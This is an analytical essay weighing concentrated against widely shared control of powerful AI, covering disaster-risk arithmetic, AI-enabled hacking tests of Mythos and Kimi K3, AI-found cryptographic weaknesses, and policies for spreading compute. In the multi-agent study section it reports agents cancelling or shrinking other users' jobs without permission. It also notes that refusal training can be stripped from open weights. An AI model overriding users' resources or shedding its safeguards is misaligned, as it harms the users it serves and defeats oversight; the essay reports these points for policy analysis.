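Giving a legislature, auditors and rival companies access to the strongest AI would make a coup harder. It would also let more people use that AI to cause a disaster, on purpose or by mistake. Critics of wide access add that competing holders will each take more risks than a single holder would.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

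Suppose each of n holders independently has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year. Each holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of holders | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
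| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

Fifty holders are as safe as five only if each of the fifty is about ten times safer.

In practice, holders of powerful AI are unlikely to fail independently. AI companies use similar training methods and hire from one another, so many of them could overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case, where all of them fail together or not at all, fifty holders are no more likely than one to have a disaster, but any disaster would happen in fifty places at once.

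Competition may also raise p itself, which would make the danger greater than the table shows. If racing doubled the risk at each of five companies from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. Companies seem to respond to rivals this way, and Anthropic gave its competitors' speed as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. But the pressure probably depends more on how close the rivals are than on how many there are. Two evenly matched companies may race as hard as ten, and a research commons well behind the frontier would add little pressure.

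The formula also gives every holder the same p. That simplification is tolerable for five companies, but an open-weight release reaches everyone, including people who want to do harm. The average user's caution then matters much less than the damage the worst few can do. The formula doesn't measure how much damage a disaster does, so a stolen database, a pandemic and one holder's permanent dictatorship each count as one disaster.

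### If attack is easier than defence

How much damage someone malicious can do with powerful AI depends largely on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A water company can withstand a thousand hackers if its own AI finds and fixes security flaws before they can exploit them, but one hacker may be enough to cause serious damage if attack is easier than defence.

The argument that some concentration of power is necessary starts from the second possibility. Advanced AI might be able to design weapons that are cheap to make and very hard to stop. A common example is mirror life, meaning bacteria built from mirror-image versions of ordinary molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Governments could try to cope without restricting the AI itself, but each method has a serious weakness:

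- **Protecting targets.** Defenders would need an answer to every such weapon, while an attacker needs only one that works. They would also need time to install the defences, and nobody can take back a model that is already public.
- **Deterrence.** The threat of retaliation has helped to prevent nuclear war partly because few states have nuclear weapons. It would work badly against terrorists, or against hundreds of groups with conflicting aims.
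- **Controlling materials.** Governments might have to watch every biology laboratory and every order for genetic material, which could be more intrusive than restricting a few AI systems.

If none of these is enough, somebody has to stop people from building or running unrestricted AI, and needs enough power to overcome those who resist. This gets harder as training gets cheaper, so the enforcer must either keep expanding its surveillance or act early, while few others have the technology.

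This argument seems right if such weapons are possible, but it justifies less concentration than people who favor concentration often want. An enforcer has to find dangerous projects and shut them down, which doesn't require owning most of the world's compute. MIRI's draft treaty would give this job to inspectors without superintelligence. Supporters of concentration can reply that inspectors with weak AI would lose to a project with strong AI. That is a real problem once a project has pulled ahead, but less of one while everyone is below an agreed limit. People could also share control of a powerful enforcer, for example by having a legislature vote on what its AI systems may do.

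Supporters of wide access reply that it arms defenders too, as Jensen Huang's open letter argued. This argument is most convincing for software, where defenders can run a model on their own code before an attacker sees it, and one repair can protect millions of users. Restrictions can also hinder defenders, since a model trained to refuse hacking requests may refuse someone investigating a break-in. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, took the episode as a sign that closed models aren't inherently safer.

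Wide access would do less to protect people from a new disease than from a software attack, because human bodies can't be updated like software. Some computers are also hard to fix quickly, such as old hospital equipment that its makers rarely update. One possible compromise is to give defenders access to a dangerous model before everyone else. Anthropic tried something close to this with its hacking model in April 2026.

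### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement, Project Glasswing, a "differential access program". The initial members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Members would use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers found them.

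Whether Glasswing was worthwhile depends on how much better Mythos was than models people could already use. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that there was little reason to restrict Mythos if older models could do much the same. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a separate conclusion about each of two skills an attacker needs.

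One skill is exploiting a known weakness, for example by working out which input will let a hacker take over a program. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

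The gain was less clear in the other skill, finding weaknesses in the first place. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

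A later study compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. According to a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have, or about 36 extra per company each month. When the study compared them with 26 large companies outside China instead, the gain was about 40%. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, since those companies are more like the members. Even 40% is a substantial benefit, although Anthropic chose the members and might have picked companies that would have disclosed more flaws anyway.

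Fixes to Microsoft's or Apple's software also protect people who never had access to Mythos, if they install the updates. Organisations that write their own software or rarely install updates gain much less. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

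Glasswing gave defenders only a short head start. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that produced working attacks in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind the best American models, but Glasswing's protection still fell far short of several years.

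### Kimi K3 and its successor

Another Chinese company, Moonshot, released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. British and American government testers had examined it first, and CAISI (2026), the American body, published the results. The testers asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

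The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would usually be harder. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so for about 20.

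Moonshot was more cautious with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. It removed hacking material from the training data but kept general programming skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
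| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. A model that is very good at programming will apparently be good at hacking even if its developer tries to prevent it. Someone with the weights could also try to restore the missing ability with further training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British testers at AISI, notes that people with the weights can often quite easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

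Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It met that aim, because anyone who wanted a free model for hacking already had a slightly better one from DeepSeek. The release therefore probably added little danger by itself. But every developer that stays just behind a competitor can use the same defence, and a series of such releases can still give everyone much stronger tools.

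Open models can help defenders at least as cheaply as they help attackers. In November an Israeli security company planted flaws in test applications and asked seven models to find them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The five closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per flaw, and none found more than DeepSeek did. These prices leave out part of the work, and the test did not include the restricted models. Still, a small hospital that could never join Glasswing could afford to check its systems this way, though it would need someone able to fix the flaws.

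### The cryptographic weaknesses

In July 2026 Anthropic used Mythos to find new attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. One attack greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very common encryption method. Neither affected systems in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both publicly.

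The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at breaking codes at almost the best possible time. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, new methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Public attacks on the candidate methods would show which ones could be trusted before everybody depended on them.

The next findings concerned methods already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the affected methods, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their techniques and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the official American post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to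 the public.

Withholding the details of the attack makes sense here because defenders don't need them. A bank can move to the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones, while an attacker would benefit from the details immediately. The move takes time, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish theirs until the first half of 2027, so publishing the attack now would probably do far more harm than good.

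This is a good case for temporary secrecy, but it also shows the risk of relying on a few holders. Two companies and one government know how to weaken systems the rest of the world still uses, and outsiders cannot check whether any of them will exploit that knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is leading the American call to change standards, also spies on foreign communications. The secrecy may not last long, because if two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, a third may well do the same.

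The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). In a statement, the companies defended continued testing, arguing that slower research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument is persuasive as long as defenders act on the findings. It would be much less so if the research found new weaknesses faster than people could replace the old methods.

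### One agent for everyone or one each

Wide access can also cause trouble when nobody intends harm. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios where AI agents had to share something scarce among several users. The users wanted different things, but reasonable compromises were available. The paper compared three arrangements: one coordinating agent served every user, each user had an agent that could message the other agents, or each user had an agent that could not.

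These are the average results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

| What the users shared | Measure of success | Coordinator | Separate agents that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for running AI jobs overnight | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding repairs to shared software | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

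In the fourth setting, users shared a food order or a travel booking, and one of them made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents. In the budget setting, separate agents that could not message one another achieved only 7% of the best value. But in the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without messaging, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

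In larger groups, many agents never did anything. In the budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, which is a problem for anyone who wants agents to be efficient and also respect one another's users. In the shared orders, agents often paid before reading a message that contained the special request.

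Fairly simple rules removed much, and sometimes all, of the gap between separate agents and the coordinator. In the budget setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's jobs by value. With that change, groups of four and eight agents beat the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

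The experiment resembles dividing compute among companies or states in that when many holders draw on something they all need, each may leave the hard decisions to the others. A world with fifty AI developers could neglect shared dangers for the same reason. The results suggest that it would help to agree on priorities and give someone the job of applying them.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for putting all the compute under one owner. Its coordinator knew every user's request and had no interests of its own, whereas a company or government would have many. The tests measured how well the agents shared a resource, so they could not detect the abuses that dividing control is meant to prevent. Companies and states also have lawyers, diplomats and years of experience with one another, which should make them better at coordinating than agents with no shared history, though their conflicts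 can be far more bitter than a dispute over a food order.

### The harm that open access adds

To judge an open release, people need to know how much more harm occurs with it than would occur without it. Attackers can already use ordinary hacking tools, older open models, and closed models whose safeguards they have bypassed. The tests of Mythos, Kimi and GLM measure what models can do in a laboratory, which is only one part of that comparison.

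Attackers are using open models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that state-affiliated hacking groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malware. But state-backed hackers might have managed much of this with a closed model or more staff. We also can't infer much from the increase about how many attacks succeeded. An amateur who could not have attacked anyone before would be a clearer case of added harm.

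The benefits are just as hard to measure. Companies report how many flaws they find, but finding a flaw prevents harm only if somebody would otherwise have exploited it before its owner repaired it. A useful study would record which models attackers used in a large sample of real break-ins, what else was available to them, and whether the victims had used similar models to defend themselves. It could compare the months before and after a major open release, although attackers and defenders usually adopt new models at about the same time.

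Even a good study of hacking would leave the most frightening risks uncertain. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about models' other abilities from its hacking tests. Software owners can often repair the damage from hacking and learn from it, so mistakenly releasing a model that helps hackers may be tolerable. The same mistake is much riskier with a model that helps people make biological weapons, because the first clear evidence of added harm could be an epidemic.

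## Ways to spread compute and what each would achieve

To spread compute, governments can buy chips for public use or restrict what the largest owners do with theirs. Volunteers can combine chips they already have. Better algorithms also help people who own few chips, without redistributing any. These methods differ greatly in how much compute they involve and who would control it.

### Public compute

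In a public compute programme, a government buys chips, or time on somebody else's, and offers them to researchers and small companies free or cheaply. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. It has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NAIRR still had no permanent legal status in September 2026. NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, but that money will go mainly to coordination and training. States, universities, companies and philanthropists are expected to contribute the computing resources.

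CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no chips yet. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, called for a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the project was missing from the state budget in May, so an independent group assembled the planning consortium with the responsible agency's approval. In November the agency recommended a publicly owned cluster where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to outside evaluators would fund it.

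A small public cluster is well suited to testing models, because testing a model usually takes much less compute than training one. But researchers could run a closed model on the cluster only if its developer gave them the weights.

Europe has more hardware. EuroHPC JU, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares them among researchers and companies. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) listed 30,324 graphics chips in operation in January, with another 27,104 to come. About 24,000 of the new ones are in JUPITER, a German machine that ranked fifth in the world in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers*. Britain's AI Research Resource has a budget of £300 million, and its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

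| Programme | AI chips | Share of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | About 5,000 | 0.03% |
| CalCompute | None yet | 0% |
| EuroHPC, including the chips to come | 57,428 | 0.36% |
| Britain's Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.03% |
| Planned EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 | 3.8% |

The NAIRR and British budget figures come from California Compute, a coalition campaigning for more public compute, so they are less reliable than the European ones. The percentages count every chip as an H100, which overstates Europe's share because many of its chips are older. The world's stock has grown a great deal since the end of 2025. Even on these generous assumptions, the existing machines in the table have less than half a percent of the total. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI, has more than four times as much compute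 as all of them together.

Only the EU's planned gigafactories, of which it now wants up to seven, come near the scale of a frontier developer. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the minimum sizes as 75,000 advanced chips at each of four medium sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones. If each chip is equivalent to three H100s, those minimums add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI used in December 2025. But even on the official timetable, the sites might not open until the second half of 2028. If the world's stock of AI computing power only doubled every year until then, 1.8 million would be about 1% of it.

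The timetable has slipped. Officials had hoped to choose the sites by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The latest extension moved the deadline for large-site bids to 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for the medium sites are due on 4 February 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

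The headline budget is €30 billion, but the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Some bidders also doubt there will be enough customers. They told reporters that very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

Governments would also have less control over the gigafactories than the word "public" suggests. Industry-led consortia will build and run them, while the EU and its member states buy computing time, as EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains. A government could decide who uses the time it buys, but the companies would presumably decide how to sell the rest. The chips would still be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in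 a €30bn bid*. European courts would have authority over the buildings and the companies running them, which would offer some protection if Washington ever cut off a cloud service. But Europe would still depend on American suppliers for its next generation of chips.

Public bodies have much more say over EuroHPC's existing supercomputers. The European Commission and 38 states sit on the governing board, alongside three private members. But the board has to share the machines widely. By January 2026 it had awarded 145 million node-hours (a node is one server, often with several chips) to 2,334 projects. That averages about seven servers per project for a year, which is useful for research but far too little to train a frontier model.

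Universities can gain some independence without training a model. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) describes how the University of California, San Diego, runs its own assistant, TritonGPT, in its supercomputing centre. Universities that do this start from open-weight models, so they can keep students' data on their own machines and prevent a supplier from changing a model halfway through an experiment. California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to build a shared network along similar lines.

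An official at San Diego said open-weight models were adequate for the "vast majority of users", but that some heavy users might need commercial ones. The university therefore also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies cut it off, it could still run a basic service, but its most demanding researchers would lose their best tools.

The main weakness of public compute is cost. NSF's Ellen Zegura expects the agency to be "priced out" of the highest-end systems, as quoted in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have good access to the next level down, close enough to the frontier that an idea tested there could be scaled up to larger systems. That seems a sensible aim for a research budget. It would give universities a better chance of discovering something important, but companies would still decide how to use the discovery at full scale.

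### A cap on ownership

A law could instead forbid any company to own more than a set share of the world's AI compute. Here is how a 10% cap would affect a company in Google's position, using Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025:

1. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents.
2. The company owned 25% of them, or 5 million.
3. The cap would allow it 10%, or 2 million.
4. It would have to give up the other 3 million.

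Selling the chips might not change who used them. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, almost all of them rented. They could rent nearly all of the 3 million from the new owners and still decide what to train, even if there were five owners instead of one.

The change would still matter a little, because no single owner could cut off as much of a developer's compute. That would protect developers from an unreasonable owner, but it would also make it harder for an owner to restrain a dangerous developer, which could move its work to another owner's computers. To spread decisions about training, a cap would have to cover the compute a company uses as well as what it owns.

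A 10% cap also guarantees only limited diversity. If it applied to everyone, there would be at least ten owners, but the five hyperscalers could still own half of the world's compute. Buyers for the rest would need a lot of money, since 3 million H100s would cost about $100 billion at the 2022 price. The most likely buyers would be other cloud companies, investment firms and rich states, rather than universities or small businesses.

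Google's chips would be particularly awkward to sell. Almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents were TPUs, so if it sold 3 million, at least about 2 million of those would have to be TPUs. Their buyers might well depend on Google for software and repairs.

A company could also comply without selling anything. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, a company with 5 million H100-equivalents that stopped buying would fall below 10% of the total in about ten months. A cap would then work as a limit on growth. Lawmakers might prefer this because they would not have to order a sale of private property, but the company would keep all its chips.

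A cap would be hard to enforce because nobody has a full register of chips, so a company near the limit could dispute its share for years. It could also put new data centres into joint ventures to stay under the limit. Epoch AI notes that outside investors and data centre developers already own parts of some sites that it attributes to a technology company. A workable cap would need the kind of chip tracking that supporters of an international treaty propose, and rules that covered control of a data centre as well as legal ownership.

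A cap would also affect only the companies that the country imposing it can regulate. An American cap might push growth towards foreign owners, which would spread compute but alarm anyone worried about the race with China.

### Separating clouds from models, and a duty to serve

Another rule could ban cloud companies from developing frontier models. Google, for example, would have to separate its cloud business from Google DeepMind. The United States did something similar to its railways in 1906, when Congress barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves. Lawmakers feared that a railway with its own coal mines would treat rival mines unfairly.

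*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) explains why the number of AI models can be a misleading guide to concentration. Several models may run on one company's cloud, use the same supplier's chips or reach customers through the same platform. A company that controls several of these layers can favour its own products, and its customers may find it expensive to leave once they have adapted their data, security and staff to its systems.

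Separating cloud companies from their AI laboratories would remove a conflict of interest. Anthropic rents chips from Google and competes with Google's models, so Google has a reason to give its own laboratory the best chips first. An independent cloud company would have no model to favour, but it would still own just as many chips and could choose who rents them. The separated laboratory would also have to rent chips, so it would lose some of its independence.

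The two halves might also perform worse apart. Google designs chips, data centres and models together, and Marciniak accepts that this kind of integration can lower costs and produce a coherent service. A long exclusive contract between the separated companies could preserve those benefits but would restore much of the original favouritism.

That is one reason to combine separation with a duty to serve, which would require a cloud company to accept all lawful customers on similar published terms, as a telephone or electricity company does. A position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes utility-style regulation alongside publicly owned cloud infrastructure, according to Lockwood's notes in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. Customers would have some protection from being cut off for commercial or political reasons. The owner would still operate the chips, but a regulator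 would have some say over access.

Shortages are the main problem with a duty to serve everyone. An electricity company can usually supply a new house without disconnecting an old one, but an executive at Nvidia said in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out". When there aren't enough chips, somebody has to decide who waits. If chips go to the highest bidder, the largest developers will get most of them, and if they go to whoever ordered first, developers that reserved capacity years ago will keep it. A regulator could set some aside for small customers, but that would require a separate rule.

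The duty would also need exceptions for safety. A cloud company should be able to refuse a customer who seems to be building a weapon, and a government may want it to refuse a developer that fails a safety test. Broad exceptions would restore much of the company's discretion, while narrow ones might force it to help someone dangerous. An independent body that heard appeals quickly would help with both problems.

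### Right-to-compute laws

Some supporters of wide access worry less about companies than about governments taking computers away from people. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. If a state restriction on that ownership or use infringes rights to property or free expression, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

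The act could help someone who runs an open-weight model at home if the state tried to ban this without good reason. But it doesn't give anyone chips or require cloud companies to accept or keep customers. Congress could also override it.

The owner of a huge data centre can invoke the act, just as a hobbyist can. A company could use it to challenge a state cap on ownership, a duty to serve or a freeze on construction. Courts could still accept the state's reasons, but the act would make such rules harder to defend. It protects existing owners from the state, so it does more to preserve the present distribution of compute than to change it.

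### Training across ordinary networks

Volunteers might be able to build a large model without a data centre by combining chips in many places. Developers already divide training among thousands of chips, usually in part through a method called data parallelism:

1. Each group of chips gets a full copy of the model and a different part of the training data.
2. Each group calculates how to improve its copy.
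3. The groups combine their changes, so that all the copies match again.
4. They repeat this many thousands of times.

Special cables make the third step fast inside a data centre, but it is very slow over the internet. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If each round of calculation took 20 seconds, the chips would be idle nearly 99% of the time.

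Newer methods let each group do hundreds of rounds alone before combining its changes with the others'. If the groups in the example combined their changes every 500 rounds, they would calculate for almost three hours between exchanges and wait about 14% of the time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of 500. The project that trained INTELLECT-1, one of the first large models built this way, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes.

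A large company can use these methods to connect several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. It may do this because no single site has enough electricity, and it remains in full control. Many independent people could also use them to train a model together, contributing chips with no central organisation coordinating them, and unlike the company's approach, this would spread control. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for this second kind of training.

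By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. These models did worse on tests than ordinary models of similar size, although their makers were mainly trying to show that the method worked. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, followed in March 2026. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and participants could join the training without anyone's approval.

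Training takes six operations per parameter per token by the usual rule of thumb, so Covenant-72B needed about 5 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly a sixth of what DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024 and 1/200 of a 10^26-operation run. The result is impressive for a group of volunteers but still far from the frontier.

Memory is one obstacle to a larger run. In the simple version of the method, each participant must hold the whole model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes, and training needs several times more. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes. A participant therefore needs a server with several expensive chips, which excludes almost everyone with an ordinary computer. Researchers are working on ways to divide one copy of the model among distant machines, but Kryś and colleagues could not say whether these methods would match the savings achieved so far.

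Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers to stay ahead even if low-communication training keeps improving. The technique lets people use scattered chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips they need. A company with millions of chips can also quickly copy any method that volunteers invent. The technique may even strengthen the largest companies, because it lets them connect data centres that are too far apart for older methods.

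The best precedent for a large volunteer effort is Folding@home, a protein simulation project that had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Its calculations suited home computers much better than training a large model does, so its size shows how many people might volunteer rather than what they could train.

If decentralised training caught up, it would spread control more widely than any public programme. Participants could keep a run going when others left, and no company could withdraw the result. But by mid-2025 nobody had built a fully decentralised system, and whoever writes the software can still strongly influence what participants train.

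The lack of a central organisation is also the method's main danger. With an ordinary open-weight model, a government can at least pressure the data centres that run it at scale. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network might have no obvious place to stop it. Someone could also divide a banned training run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small, apparently legal job. People who want to limit compute everywhere therefore have good reason to worry about these methods long before they can produce a frontier model.

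### Does compute still decide who leads?

All these methods matter less if better algorithms can replace chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in models' abilities came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the computing used had typically been too high.

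By those figures, a frontier training run is close to what a public computer could do. If JUPITER's 24,000 chips each achieved 40% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The roughly 5,000 chips in the NAIRR pilot would need nine to ten months. On this measure, Europe already has enough public compute to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models, if it turned away JUPITER's other users for about two months.

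But Europe would also need Anthropic's algorithms, data and staff. A final training run doesn't include the experiments that came before it. Researchers try many ideas, most of which fail. A company with more chips can try more ideas and test the promising ones on a larger scale. This helps explain why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A public laboratory that could do one large run but few experiments would probably train a mediocre model.

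Kaplan's figures also make limits based on training compute look weaker. If the California and New York safety laws count operations as Kaplan does, most of the year's Claude models fall below the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 is 100 times lower, which leaves a much larger margin.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with one thirty-sixth of the leader's chips could match the leader's current model in two years, if it had access to the same improvements. But the leader could use those improvements too, so if neither bought more chips, the leader would still have 36 times as much effective compute.

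The price of using AI follows a similar pattern. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

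These estimates hold the score fixed, so they measure how quickly the price of an existing ability falls. A hospital, school or small company may need only that ability, in which case cheaper AI can help it more than a share in a data centre. But someone who wants to find new weaknesses in cryptography or speed up AI research will usually want the best model available. The largest holders of compute can build that model first, keep it to themselves, run more copies of it and give it more time to work on each problem. By the time others can afford the same ability, those holders may have something better.

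Open-weight models let abilities spread further, and the best ones are some months behind the strongest public models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026.

That lag is much shorter than chip ownership would suggest. Chinese companies own only a little over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips, but they make the best open-weight models. They can rent more chips abroad, learn from published research and train their models on answers from stronger ones. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. Compute alone therefore doesn't decide how companies rank, and a company with far fewer chips can stay fairly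 close to the leader.

A comparison of public models also leaves out models that the leading companies have not released, so the real lag is probably longer. Even at the current pace, a lead of a few months lets a company charge high prices and find software flaws before others can. The same lag would matter far more if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

The spread of open-weight models also depends on a few companies that have large clusters and choose to publish the models they train. If those companies stopped publishing, volunteers would have to train the successors. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a group limited to a training run the size of Covenant-72B would need about three years to match what 10^26 operations can do today.
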